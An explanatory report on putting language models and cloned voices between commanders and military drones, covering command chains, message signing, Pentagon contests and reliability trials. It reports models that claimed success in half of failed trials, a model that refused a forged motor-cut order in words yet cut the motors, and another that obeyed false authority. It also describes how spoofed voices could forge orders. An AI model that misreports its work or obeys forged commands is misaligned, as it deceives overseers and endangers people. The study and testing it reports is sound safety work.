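# Language models and cloned voices in the command of military drones: forged orders and human control

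## How does an order reach a military drone?

Military drones are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats with no crew aboard. People steer them from a distance or set them to carry out a task by themselves, and armed forces use them to watch, relay radio traffic, carry supplies and attack. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (2015), the US Marine Corps' doctrine manual for drones, begins its history of them in the First World War, when the British converted biplanes into remotely piloted flying torpedoes. For most of the time since, commanders have given their orders to a trained crew, who then operated the drone.

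Two newer technologies, language models and voice cloning, affect that arrangement. A language model is a program, trained on text, that can interpret instructions and produce text, code or calls to other software. When connected to a drone, it can turn a commander's sentence into flight commands, a job the crew used to do. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. An enemy who can clone a commander's voice might be able to give orders to that commander's drones. How well this would work depends on what happens between the spoken order and the drone's response.

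### An order passed along by people

Suppose an infantry company commander gives an order to look at the north side of the bridge and report vehicles. No aircraft can carry out the order yet.

Braszko and Marvel, analysts at the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, describe the next steps in their 2025 handbook on small drones. A leader briefs the operator on the objective, flight path, altitudes, radio frequencies, emergency procedures and no-fly areas. At this stage people are turning the sentence into a plan, and they make further decisions as they do so. In one example from the handbook, a unit's standing rules keep its short-range drones below 200 feet and within 500 metres of the platoon, and flights inside those limits rarely need anyone else's clearance. If the bridge lies well beyond those limits, the request goes through the battalion's operations staff to the brigade's airspace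 staff, who have to fit the flight around helicopters and artillery.

The operator works at a ground control station, which can be a laptop, a van, a module on a ship or a fixed building. In the Marine manual, the smallest drones have two crew positions, one for flying and one for monitoring the mission. The larger RQ-7B Shadow has three: an aircraft commander, a pilot, and an operator for the camera and other sensors. For the bridge, the operator picks a point on a map, sets a height and turns the camera, which again translates a plan into commands that the aircraft can execute.

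Those commands travel over the control link, the radio or network connection that carries commands to a drone and the drone's reports back. The autopilot, a small onboard computer and its software, receives them. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, an introduction to one of the main open-source autopilots, lists a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer as the minimum sensors. The autopilot uses their readings to calculate how the aircraft is moving and adjusts the motors to hold it steady. It can also take off, land and fly a stored route. All of this is automatic flight, with nobody on the ground balancing the aircraft.

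People decide beforehand what a drone should do when something goes wrong. According to the US Marine Corps manual, operators of US military drones prepare for every flight a lost-link profile, which the aircraft follows if the control link fails. PX4 users can set similar responses for when the battery runs low or the vehicle crosses a geofence, a software boundary it may not leave. The aircraft might land, hold its position or fly back to a chosen point.

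The drone then sends pictures back over the link, and the operator or an analyst judges what they show, such as whether a shape beside a road is a truck. This judgement is also a human decision, though it is easy to overlook. The report goes to the commander by voice, digital message or preset form, and the commander may redirect the drone in flight.

### The messages on the link

Most open-source drones use MAVLink, a message format that Lorenz Meier released in 2009, to communicate over the control link. Its developers describe it as very lightweight, and it adds 8 or 12 bytes to each packet, depending on the version. It allows up to 255 vehicles, ground stations and other systems on one network. The ground station sends commands such as "arm the motors", "take off" or "fly to this coordinate", and the drone sends back its position, battery level and flight mode. A person or a program therefore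 has to convert a description such as "the north side of the bridge" into a latitude, a longitude and a height before the ground station can send it in a command.

Many military drones use links other than MAVLink. NATO's interface standard, STANAG 4586, is meant to let members' drones and control stations work together. An experiment on a MAVLink aircraft can show how a design works or fails, but not whether a particular military drone has the same weakness.

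### The same order, passed along by software

The middle of an automated chain already exists in experimental form. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, built a program called DroneServer that connects language models to MAVLink drones, and they tested it in simulation and on three real quadcopters. In its interactive mode the operator types. Put speech at both ends and a group of drones in place of one, and the bridge order would travel like this:

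1. The commander speaks the order into a radio or headset. This is the same human decision as before.
2. Speech recognition, software that turns spoken words into text, writes the order down. This is translation, and a wrong word here passes into every later step.
3. The language model receives the text along with a list of functions it may request, such as taking off or flying to a coordinate. DroneServer offers 98 of them. The model's output is a series of requests with the numbers filled in. This too is translation, though it includes choices the commander never made: which bridge, how far north of it, how high.
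4. An orchestrator, software between the commander and a group of unmanned vehicles that turns one order into tasks for each vehicle, divides the work. It might send one drone to the north bank and post another halfway to relay the signal. The Pentagon has run a contest for software of this kind. A language model may sit inside the orchestrator or in front of it.
5. A checking program compares each request with fixed rules. In DroneServer it can pass the request on, refuse it or demand confirmation first. The check is automatic. A person approves the plan at this point only if the designers have put one there.
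6. The accepted commands go over the control link, and each autopilot flies its aircraft. This is automatic flight, exactly as in the crewed chain.
7. Image software labels what the cameras pick up, and the language model words a report. An analyst's judgement has become an automatic classification followed by a translation.
8. A synthetic voice reads the report aloud: three trucks, north side, stationary. What to do about them is again for the commander to decide.

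The autopilot flies the aircraft, not the language model. Ramos Silva and Burke keep the two layers strictly apart. The model works on a scale of seconds, while the autopilot corrects the aircraft's balance hundreds of times a second without the model or the network, so a slow reply from a distant data centre leaves the drone hovering. For long missions, DroneServer loads the whole route onto the autopilot and leaves the model only to monitor the flight. Fixed rules on the server order the drone to return home when the battery falls to 25 per cent and to land at 10 per cent, whatever the model is doing.

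An operator's knowledge is hard to write down in full, though. Ramos Silva and Burke had to add a function that only waits, an instruction no human pilot needs. Without it, they report, a model requests take-off and then immediately requests flight to the destination, and the aircraft flies into the ground before it has gained height. They treat the model throughout as an "untrusted commander" whose every request the server must check, partly because a model can produce a confident command that corresponds to nothing in the order.

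Between the two ends, the crewed chain had a leader, perhaps an airspace officer, an operator and perhaps an analyst. Each translated the order, and each could also have stopped to ask whether the commander meant the road bridge or the railway bridge. A software chain keeps that chance to object only where its designers build it in. There is still a case for the software. Braszko and Marvel warn that fast-moving, high-stress missions can overwhelm operators, and the Marine manual describes crews "zoning out" on long surveillance flights. One person can brief one pilot quickly enough, but would find it much harder to brief the pilots of forty drones while the trucks are moving.

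### How much the machine decides

"Autonomous" has at least two meanings in this field, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In 2015 the US Marine Corps described its Raven, Wasp and Puma drones, which are small, hand-launched reconnaissance aircraft, as "fully autonomous", meaning that they could fly a route without a person steering them. Debates about autonomous weapons are instead about who or what picks the target.

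The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has the most useful vocabulary for that question. The least autonomous system is the remotely operated platform, which an operator actively controls from elsewhere. A semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track and rank possible targets and may time its own shot, but it should engage only the targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that needs no guidance after launch can fall into this class. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive includes operator-supervised systems in this class. They choose targets by themselves, but people can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

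A spoken order can select a specific target or only describe a kind of target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The orders "attack the column on the bridge" and "attack any tanks north of the river" may sound alike over a radio, but a weapon acting on the second would select its own targets.

People often describe these arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. These terms apply to only one function at a time. In the bridge mission, a commander could be in the loop for the plan, on the loop for the route, and have no part in keeping the aircraft level. A person on the loop also needs time to notice a mistake and a working link to correct it. Whether either arrangement amounts to "meaningful human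 control", a disputed standard in arms control, is a separate question.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the bridge order, which involves no weapon. The order could still lead to harm if the reconnaissance report, "three trucks, north side," is wrong and somebody fires artillery at the north side because of it.

### Who spoke, what arrived, and who had the right

Spoofing means making a false message, signal or voice seem to come from a trusted source. The usual safeguard is authentication, which means checking that a message comes from its claimed sender and has not been altered. An order is valid only if the speaker is who the listener thinks they are, the words arrive unchanged, and the speaker has the authority to give that order to that drone. Any of these conditions can fail while the others are met, but discussions of drone security tend to treat an authenticated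 order as a valid one.

MAVLink's optional signatures let a drone check that a message came from a sender with the right secret key. In the scheme described in MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the ground station and the drone store the same 32-byte key. The sender runs the key, the message and a timestamp through a hash function, a calculation whose result changes completely if any part of the input changes, and attaches the first 48 bits of the result. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. It also rejects a message that an enemy has recorded and sent again, because the timestamp is out of date. Signing does not encrypt the message, so anyone listening can still read it, and PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists the default setting as "disabled".

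A valid signature shows that a device holding the key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not who was using the device. It shows even less about a spoken order, because the ground station signs the commands only after speech recognition software and a language model have processed the order. The signature will be valid even if an impostor spoke the order or the speech software wrote "south" when the commander said "north". Readback, in which the recipient repeats an order to its sender before anyone acts on it, is good at catching wrong words but much less help against an impostor, who will confirm the forged order.

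Authority is even harder to reduce to a calculation, because it depends on rank, unit and the current mission. Marine doctrine allows only the appropriate commander to divert an airborne drone to a more urgent task. A captain may not be entitled to take the aircraft away from the battalion it is supporting, even if the voice is genuine and the words arrive intact. Software can enforce part of this. DroneServer, for instance, can let a program watch a mission without letting it give commands. But that permission belongs to a program or an account, so someone still has to make sure the right person is using it.

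Synthetic speech enters the chain in two places, which call for different precautions. The system uses a synthetic voice to read out the report. This voice need not resemble anybody's, and the main worry is whether the report is true, since a sentence about three trucks sounds equally fluent whether or not the trucks are there. An enemy can also imitate a commander's voice to give an order, which works only if a person or a program accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity. A force that does not use spoken reports would still be vulnerable to this imitation, because people already take orders from voices on a radio.

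## Are armed forces putting language models between commanders and drones?

The US military is testing software that turns a commander's spoken order into tasks for a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and at least two bids in its main contest included a language model. The public accounts so far describe contests, trials and demonstrations, and none shows a unit using a language model to direct drones on operations. The US Army also has thousands of licences for a different voice-control program, which contained no language model when its maker described it in March 2025.

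News about this technology tends not to make clear whether a company or ministry has only announced the software, has built it, has tested it with soldiers, or has units using it every day. A signed partnership can produce much the same headline as a field trial.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

The main American effort is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) challenge. Three bodies launched it on 13 January 2026: the US Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (a drone office under Special Operations Command). In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), they offered up to $100 million, which they expected to divide among several winners. The software must accept orders by voice, text or touch and work with vehicles from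 any manufacturer.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. He also wanted the person in charge to understand at all times what the system was doing and why. The Pentagon specified the result but left the method to the companies, and the announcement does not mention language models.

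Companies had twelve days to apply, until 25 January. That is too short to write an orchestrator from scratch, so the entrants were presumably offering versions of products they already had. The contest runs in sprints of increasing difficulty. A company that fails a sprint is eliminated, and nobody can join after the first sprint begins. Companies that do well move straight into contracts to supply the software at scale, so AVO is a way of choosing suppliers as well as a prize.

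Much of the public detail about the later stages comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (13 February 2026), which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*. The first stage involves only software, and live vehicles come later. The companies then have to develop "target-related awareness and sharing" and, finally, handle everything from "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, counts five phases over six months and interprets the last as including engagement, meaning an attack on a target. "Launch to termination" could refer only to a drone's full flight. But Michael Dodd, a senior Pentagon official, said at the competition's launch that the software would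 directly affect the vehicles' "lethality", so the organisers clearly had more than observation in mind.

The contest has run past its six-month schedule. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon reported progress but named no winners. It will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested each entry live to see whether it lightened the operator's workload and could bring different kinds of unmanned vehicle together. The entries therefore belong in the "tested" class. Neither outlet reports which companies are still competing, how many vehicles one operator controlled, or how often the software got an order wrong.

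### What the language models would do

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the best-documented role of any supplier in the contest. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had submitted no bid of its own and that two of its existing partners had chosen to include its open-source model in theirs. Most of the other details are less certain because they come from people Bloomberg did not name. They said that the Pentagon had accepted both bids. Two of them said that the model would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets.

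Bloomberg's reporter also saw one of the bids, dated the last day for entries. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, led the bid and would provide the interface through which the operator directs the swarm. Sierra Nevada Corporation would fit the parts together, and a start-up called Noda AI would provide the orchestration software that controls the drones. According to the Los Angeles Times, a diagram in the bid places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, in a section titled "Orchestrator". In that position, the software would translate the operator's orders into the instructions that every later program works from.

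Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so the contractor would not need a connection to OpenAI's data centres. A unit near the front might not have that connection. OpenAI would also not automatically see the orders passing through the model.

SpaceX and its AI company xAI reportedly have a much larger role than OpenAI. According to The Decoder, they are working together across the whole project, while OpenAI's contribution is limited to functions such as voice control. xAI makes the language model Grok, so their entry probably uses a language model, but there is no public description of how the entry works or what the model does in it. According to *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* (2026), a report by the Russian technology outlet CNews, Bloomberg also named the software company Palantir as a participant, and news emerged in April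 that Google had withdrawn.

Some defence officials were uneasy about the idea. Several people told Bloomberg that generative AI, which includes language models, should translate commands but not control how the drones behave. Several also worried about it turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

Limiting the language model to translation, as they wanted, is easy for some orders and very hard for others. One example the Pentagon gave contestants was an order to move all the "pods" of unmanned boats 5 kilometres east. The software only has to find the boats, calculate their new positions and perhaps ask whether "all" includes a pod that is halfway through another job. Donovan's announcement concerned a different kind of order, one that states an effect. Suppose a commander says to keep a river crossing closed until dawn. A person or a program then has to choose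 how many boats to send, where to put them and what they should do when a ferry approaches. A language model that makes those choices is doing more than translating. If it passes the order on unchanged, another program makes the choices, so limiting the language model to translation does not by itself involve a person in them.

The Applied Intuition bid shows how this could happen. Its OpenAI component may be only a translator, but the bid also includes NODA AI's software. In a February 2026 press release, NODA AI (2026) compared the software it was building to a chess player, with other companies' vehicles as the pieces, and promised "adaptive reasoning" and tactics in real time. It did not say whether a language model does this reasoning. So the assurance about OpenAI's model, even if accurate, covers only one part of the system, and another part is meant to make tactical decisions.

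On 17 August the same start-up, NODA AI (2026), announced that the Pentagon had awarded it a $100 million contract to spread its orchestrator across the armed forces. The sum matches the maximum prize money for AVO, but the company does not mention the contest or a language model in its announcement. It says that missions will continue "in accordance with the commander's intent" as communications degrade. The vehicles would therefore keep carrying out an order after the commander could no longer change it, so a misunderstood or forged order could do more harm. These are the company's claims about its own product, and the contract is not evidence of how well the software performs.

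### Voice control without a language model

The US Army has tried a program called Anura, from Primordial Labs, on its small drones. Military Times reported in March 2025 on a demonstration in a park in Leesburg, Virginia, where an operator with a headset and a push-to-talk radio told a quadcopter to climb to 125 feet and then move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. The infantry commander's order was nearly the same, but with a bridge instead of a goal.

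According to Lee Ritholtz, the company's chief executive, Anura works out what the speaker intends, breaks it into a sequence of instructions for the drone, follows the progress of each instruction and can change them along the way. It adds to the drone's own autonomy without replacing it, much as Ramos Silva and Burke's DroneServer leaves the flying to the autopilot. Ritholtz said that Anura used no large language models and ran entirely locally, without outside AI servers. He also dismissed older voice systems that made people memorise set phrases as "doomed to fail", and said that Anura accepts the same order in many wordings.

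Ritholtz did not explain the technique, but earlier Army research shows one way to do it. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables conversational AI between Soldiers, robots* (2020) describes the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface (JUDI), a system for talking to robots. JUDI uses a statistical classifier that needs only hundreds of examples of human-robot dialogue to learn a task. The classifier compares a sentence with a list of possible meanings and picks the most likely one. It can pick the wrong one, and it cannot correctly interpret an order that fits nothing on the list, but it also cannot produce a command that its designers did not include. A language model can handle a wider range of wording, but it can also produce commands its designers did not intend unless a separate program checks its output.

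These accounts mostly describe the US Army testing Anura rather than fielding it. According to Roaten, in *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units*, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division were to try it with three types of small drone in exercises during 2025. The company said the Army held at least 8,000 licences, which a company spokesperson said were for "experimentation, testing, and training". Roaten also reports that Green Berets and Rangers, two of the Army's special operations forces, were already using Anura to command drones. This is the closest to fielding that any of these accounts describes, though Roaten does not say whether they used it on real missions.

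In October 2026, Primordial Labs and General Dynamics Land Systems, a maker of armoured vehicles, agreed to explore natural-language control of combat vehicles (Singsit, 2026, *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*). By then, more than a year and a half had passed since Ritholtz's statement about language models, and the company may have changed its design.

Anura is some evidence that an army can talk to its drones without a language model. The reasons for wanting voice control apply with or without one. Ritholtz points out that a thousand people cannot control a thousand drones, and that menus and buttons stop working when a screen has too many objects on it. Forged orders are also a danger in either case.

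### Demonstrations and programmes elsewhere

The most aggressive public demonstration comes from Scout AI, an American company whose orchestrator is called Fury. NextGen Defense describes the company's footage of a search-and-destroy mission that began with a spoken order. Fury confirmed the order and sent several ground vehicles to hidden positions. Drones took off from the vehicles, then searched for and found the target. One drone attacked it while another watched and produced a report afterwards.

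According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury gives each vehicle its task in natural language, follows the mission and changes the plan as the situation develops. When one aircraft identifies the target, Fury redirects the others and arranges the next actions by itself. Neither account mentions a language model, but Fury probably contains one, because it writes orders for other software in ordinary sentences.

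The *Swarm control* article describes the human operator as "in the loop for supervision", but a person who only supervises is on the loop, not in it. The difference matters because the mission ended in an attack, and neither account makes clear whether a person approved the strike itself or only the order that started the mission. Scout AI chose what to film and release. The footage is evidence that Fury completed this mission at least once, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

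Other American companies sell software with a similar purpose that does not depend on plain language. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* gives the example of Anduril's Lattice, which combines sensor data and lets an operator assign high-level tasks to autonomous systems. An orchestrator, like a voice interface, therefore does not need a language model.

In Russia, the state news agency TASS has reported a system for controlling groups of ground and air robots through an app, by voice or typed text. CNews, which relayed the report, says the developer is a resident company of a research and production centre called Ushkuynik, but does not name the company. The system recognises the operator's command, checks whether the robots can do the task, divides the mission among them and waits for the operator to confirm it by hand. The operator can then track the robots, end the mission or give them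 new targets.

As described, this design keeps a human in the loop, at least for the plan. The manual confirmation might also stop some forgeries, since an impostor on the radio would presumably still need somebody with the app to approve the result. But CNews describes only checks on whether the robots can do the job, and mentions none on who gave the order. The only evidence that the system works is the developer's word, and the developer did not say whether it uses a language model.

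The British Army has tested a drone swarm in the field. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reports eight weeks of experiments with eight uncrewed aircraft, and Army operators now have the test bed for further trials. Two industry teams, one led by Applied Intuition, supplied competing versions. Dstl's account mentions neither voice control nor a language model, so it doesn't show that Britain has tried the American contest design, which included OpenAI's model. Noda AI also listed the UK Ministry of Defence as a customer in its February release, without saying what the ministry bought.

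The Russian and British cases do not show what China, Ukraine, Israel or the rest of NATO may be building. The table lists how far the development of each of these systems has progressed and who reported it.

| System | Furthest stage with public evidence | Whose evidence | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVO contest entries | Tested by the Pentagon; results unpublished | Pentagon, through Newsroom America and ExecutiveGov | In at least two of the original bids |
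| Anura | Army trials; some use by special operations forces | Company and reporters at a demonstration | None in March 2025 |
| Noda AI's orchestrator | Contract announced | Company | Not stated |
| Fury | Built; one strike demonstration | Company footage | Probable |
| Russian voice-control system | Built, if the claim is true | Unnamed developer, through TASS | Not stated |
| British swarm test bed | Tested by the Army | Government laboratory | None mentioned |
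| Voice control for General Dynamics vehicles | Announced | The two companies | Not stated |

### Systems that answer back

Most of these programs send information to the operator as well as taking orders, but few are described as doing so aloud. The clear exception is JUDI, which the Army Research Laboratory designed for speech in both directions, so that a robot could report its progress or ask a soldier to clarify an instruction. Asking for clarification would restore the chance to query an unclear order that exists in a crewed chain of command. In 2020 the researchers were still preparing to test JUDI on physical robots in the field. Ritholtz mentions feedback from the drones in Anura, and Fury produces a written report for the commander, but it is not clear that either program speaks.

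None of the accounts of AVO, Anura, Fury or JUDI mentions a system that speaks in a copy of a real person's voice. The US Army has a voice-cloning tool, Ghost Machine, but that is not evidence that it uses cloned voices to pass orders to its own units. It would have little reason to do so, and giving a drone a familiar officer's voice would make it harder for people on the radio to tell the software from the officer.

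### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is preparing an organisation that could put orchestrators into regular service. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put a four-star officer in charge of both buying drones and using them in operations. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

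The team's leaders have close ties to the AVO contest. Owen West, the team's chief executive, is on leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which helped launch AVO. Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer, spoke for the contest in the Pentagon's November update. The new command would be an obvious place to use the winning software, but the Pentagon has not announced plans to use it there.

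The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. In a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), West and Strasiser set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead it. The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Creating it takes an act of Congress, but West and Strasiser wrote that if no legislation came, the defense secretary could delegate the authorities he already has. They also set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for instructing the armed services on new career fields in robotics. People in those careers could do the work that an orchestrator leaves to humans, including checking its plan before the drones move.

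## How reliably can a language model turn an order into drone actions?

Most leading language models carry out a short, simple order for one simulated drone at least nine times in ten. Long missions and orders to several drones go wrong much more often, and in one large study the model reported success in half of the failed trials. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation and from written rather than spoken orders.

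### What the model gets to decide

The simplest design uses the language model as a parser, which picks a command from a fixed list and fills in the details. Given the order "look at the north side of the bridge", it might pick "fly to" and supply a position and a height. The model can still supply a position at the wrong bridge, but ordinary software does everything after that, including flying the drone.

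A model can instead write a program or a whole mission plan, which lets it choose the route, the order of the stops and which drone goes where. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the operator types one sentence, for instance that one of the houses may be on fire. The model then writes short programs that mark places to inspect on a map and send out up to five simulated drones. In 244 of 255 missions, at least one picture returned as a possible sighting showed the incident. Many of the other pictures were false alarms. A typical mission produced 37 pictures, and for forest fires only a little over half of them showed the fire.

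In an early version, the model also wrote the code that divided the routes among the drones. One model silently changed the scale of the coordinates, which shifted every route. Sautenkov and colleagues replaced the model-written code with a fixed function. In general, it makes sense to use ordinary software rather than a language model for geometry that the software can do exactly.

In twelve of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, the model produces its command, program or plan once and has no further role. In the third design, an agent, the model requests a flight function, reads the result, and repeats this until it declares the mission finished. DroneServer works this way. An agent can react to unexpected events, but it also decides when to check the drone's position, whether to try again and when to stop, and it can get any of these decisions wrong.

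In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six models this kind of control over groups of simulated drones. Without extra support, the models struggled to complete even simple group tasks reliably. They did substantially better with planning tools made for the task and automatic prompts sent when a model left something unfinished. Models that used more text, and so cost more to run, were not reliably better.

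### The DroneServer trials

Ramos Silva and Burke, of the University of California, Irvine, wrote ten missions in plain English. Six form the basic test. The model must hover at 20 metres, fly 60 metres north, fly a square, upload and run a three-point route, return to the launch point, and change an autopilot setting. They call these six "flying missions", although the last needs no flight.

The main trials covered eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting one Grok model twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. Each model tried each mission five times on each of two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. With smaller tests of other models, the study includes over 1,000 simulated flights. The researchers judged every flight from recorded flight data and ignored the model's output about it.

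On ArduPilot, eight of the eleven models completed at least 90 per cent of their attempts at the six missions, and the weakest completed 76 per cent. On PX4, seven models completed at least 90 per cent, and the weakest completed 60 per cent. Uploading a route caused much of the difference. On PX4, three models succeeded at it every time and three failed every time, even after the researchers fixed a fault in their server. In the remaining failures, the drone took off and climbed but stayed above its launch point.

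Five attempts per mission are enough to show that most leading models can handle orders of this kind, but not which model is best. A fixed script with no language model completed all eight of the missions it could run, so for a mission programmed in advance, a language model only adds ways to fail. The advantage of a language model is that it can accept orders nobody has programmed.

The models were bad at keeping time. The hover mission asked for about ten seconds in the air, and all 110 attempts passed because the researchers scored only the height and the landing. The median hover lasted 8.3 seconds, with a range of 1.1 to 26.7, and only 26 attempts came within two seconds of the requested time. A model has no clock, so it can let time pass only by making another request and waiting for the answer. In nine cases a model wrote that it would wait ten seconds and ended the wait in the same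 message. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a model can be relied on to wait at least a certain time but not to meet a deadline. An order to be over a bridge at exactly six o'clock would need a timer in ordinary software.

In the study, models running locally, without a data centre, did much worse. The two small models that finished the set of missions on a laptop passed only the basic hover and a test of the flight boundary. Models on the laptop typically took 14 to 35 seconds per decision, compared with roughly one to three seconds for the large online models. Each local model flew each mission only once, and a military vehicle could carry a far more powerful computer than a laptop. Still, the results for large online models are weak evidence of how well a small model would perform at the front.

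### Real aircraft and a long mission

The real-aircraft tests produced 27 scored trials, of which 25 passed. The researchers flew small quadcopters inside netted cages, with a safety pilot who could take over by radio. In one mission that was new to the models, they had to roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land. Models from five companies each managed this on both an ArduPilot and a PX4 aircraft. The study reports this as ten out of ten, but that is the number of model and aircraft pairings that eventually worked, not a success rate, because it took twenty attempts. A sixth model succeeded on its fifth attempt, after spending too long reasoning on earlier ones. These flights show that the software can command real aircraft, but not how it would perform over several kilometres.

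The long mission was a survey of sixteen points that took more than ten minutes. Six of the nine scored trials failed when a model supervised it. In a different survey, the server kept track of the mission instead, and a simple script gave the commands. That survey ran for 37.8 minutes and completed every item, even though the controlling program was disconnected for four minutes.

Ramos Silva and Burke attribute the failures to where the mission information was stored. The starting point, the legs already flown and the test for whether the mission was finished were stored only in the model's context window, the text it can use to produce its next reply. The server tracked one leg at a time, yet some of its messages said the whole mission was complete, and models treated those messages as correct. The researchers propose that the part of the system that stores the mission's progress should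 also report it. They argue that this would help more than a better model or prompt.

The diagnosis fits the evidence, though the evidence is only nine trials, one per model. Three models finished the survey, so the model's ability matters too. Under the remedy, no model revises the route in flight, so the drone loses the flexibility that is the main reason for using an agent.

### What the safety checks stopped

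In another mission, the order was to fly 50 kilometres north, far beyond the geofence. No aircraft left the permitted area in any of the 110 trials. The models refused the order in 48 trials. In the other 62, they tried to carry it out and the server blocked the command. Without the server's safety checks, the models' refusals would have prevented the flight in fewer than half of the trials. The checks added about a tenth of a millisecond to each command.

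The geofence would not stop a flight to the wrong bridge if that bridge lay inside the boundary.

The checks were weaker against a malicious order, which claimed false authority and told the model to cut the motors. In the main trials, Grok 4.20 cut the motors all ten times with reasoning switched off and refused every time with reasoning switched on. The server required confirmation before cutting the motors, but it accepted that confirmation from the model itself. In one trial, GPT-5.2 refused the order in its reply and then triggered an emergency stop that cut the motors anyway. The researchers seem generous in counting that trial as a pass on the grounds that their server should have required confirmation. The fixed limits on height and position held throughout.

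All of this research is civilian. In the trials, a language model commanded one multirotor drone at a time, with no weapons and no enemy jamming the control link. The researchers wrote their own safety tests, and no outside team tried to break the system.

### Several drones at once

In *MultiUAV-Plat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology tested models on groups of 3 to 30 simulated drones. Their benchmark has 1,500 tasks written in ordinary language, such as searching an area, patrolling it or assigning drones to targets. A model gets information only about what is near its drones, and it passes a task only if it meets all of the task's hidden conditions, typically about four.

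The researchers compared a general-purpose agent loop with Agent4Drone, their own program, which adds separate steps for memory, planning and checking. Overall pass rates ran from 30.6 per cent for the general loop with the weakest model to 70.3 per cent for Agent4Drone with the strongest. The type of task made just as much difference:

| Type of task | General loop with Doubao | Agent4Drone with DeepSeek |
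|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 79% | 98% |
| Delivery | 48% | 97% |
| Communication | 59% | 97% |
| Navigation | 32% | 75% |
| Search | 24% | 70% |
| Coordinating several drones | 17% | 54% |

In many of the failures, the model met most of the conditions but missed one drone or one target. In Agent4Drone's best run, drones passed 99 per cent of the checks on whether they had moved the right distance in the right direction, but only 52 per cent of the checks on whether they had photographed the right target. At those rates, a drone given the bridge order would almost always fly where the model sent it but would photograph the trucks only about half the time.

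Even these scores may overstate the models' reliability. The programs could use the simulator to check whether they had completed a task correctly and try again if they had not. Commanders in the field have no such check.

Models do better on tests that involve no flying. *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) scored 17 models on written dialogues between a drone agent and its operator. Several models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for both completing the task and obeying safety rules. Their scores for coping with the network fell by up to 30 to 40 per cent when the simulated connection was poor, which is a bad sign for any force that expects jamming. In *UAVBench* (2025), leading models came close to human performance on multiple-choice questions about perception, rules and physics but still had trouble with those about coordinating several agents.

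### When the order is spoken

The usual measure of accuracy in speech recognition is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker said.

Air traffic control is probably the closest well-studied equivalent to military radio. According to *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers, researchers in 2024 adapted OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser to air traffic control speech. The adapted version got 1.2 per cent of words wrong on clean recordings and 16.7 per cent on real radio traffic, compared with 24 per cent for the unadapted version on the same traffic. An army would therefore have good reason to train a recogniser on its own call signs and vocabulary.

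Other noisy recordings give worse results. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports an error rate of 32.4 per cent on audio from body-worn cameras, where people move about, interrupt and talk over each other. A soldier's microphone would pick up similar audio. The sample was only 484 words, so the figure is imprecise. Cleaning up the noise first made the transcripts worse. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports error rates from 38.7 to 94.9 per cent for dictation systems when several people talked in the background and the microphone was far from the speaker. Most of those errors were missing words, and one system often returned no text.

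Missing words are often safer than wrong ones, because a gap in the order can prompt the software to ask again. If "north" becomes "south", the order is still complete and makes sense. The speech recogniser in *REMORA* (2026), a voice-controlled memory assistant, got 10.6 per cent of the words wrong when speech was about three times as powerful as the background noise, and nearly all of these errors were substituted words rather than missing ones.

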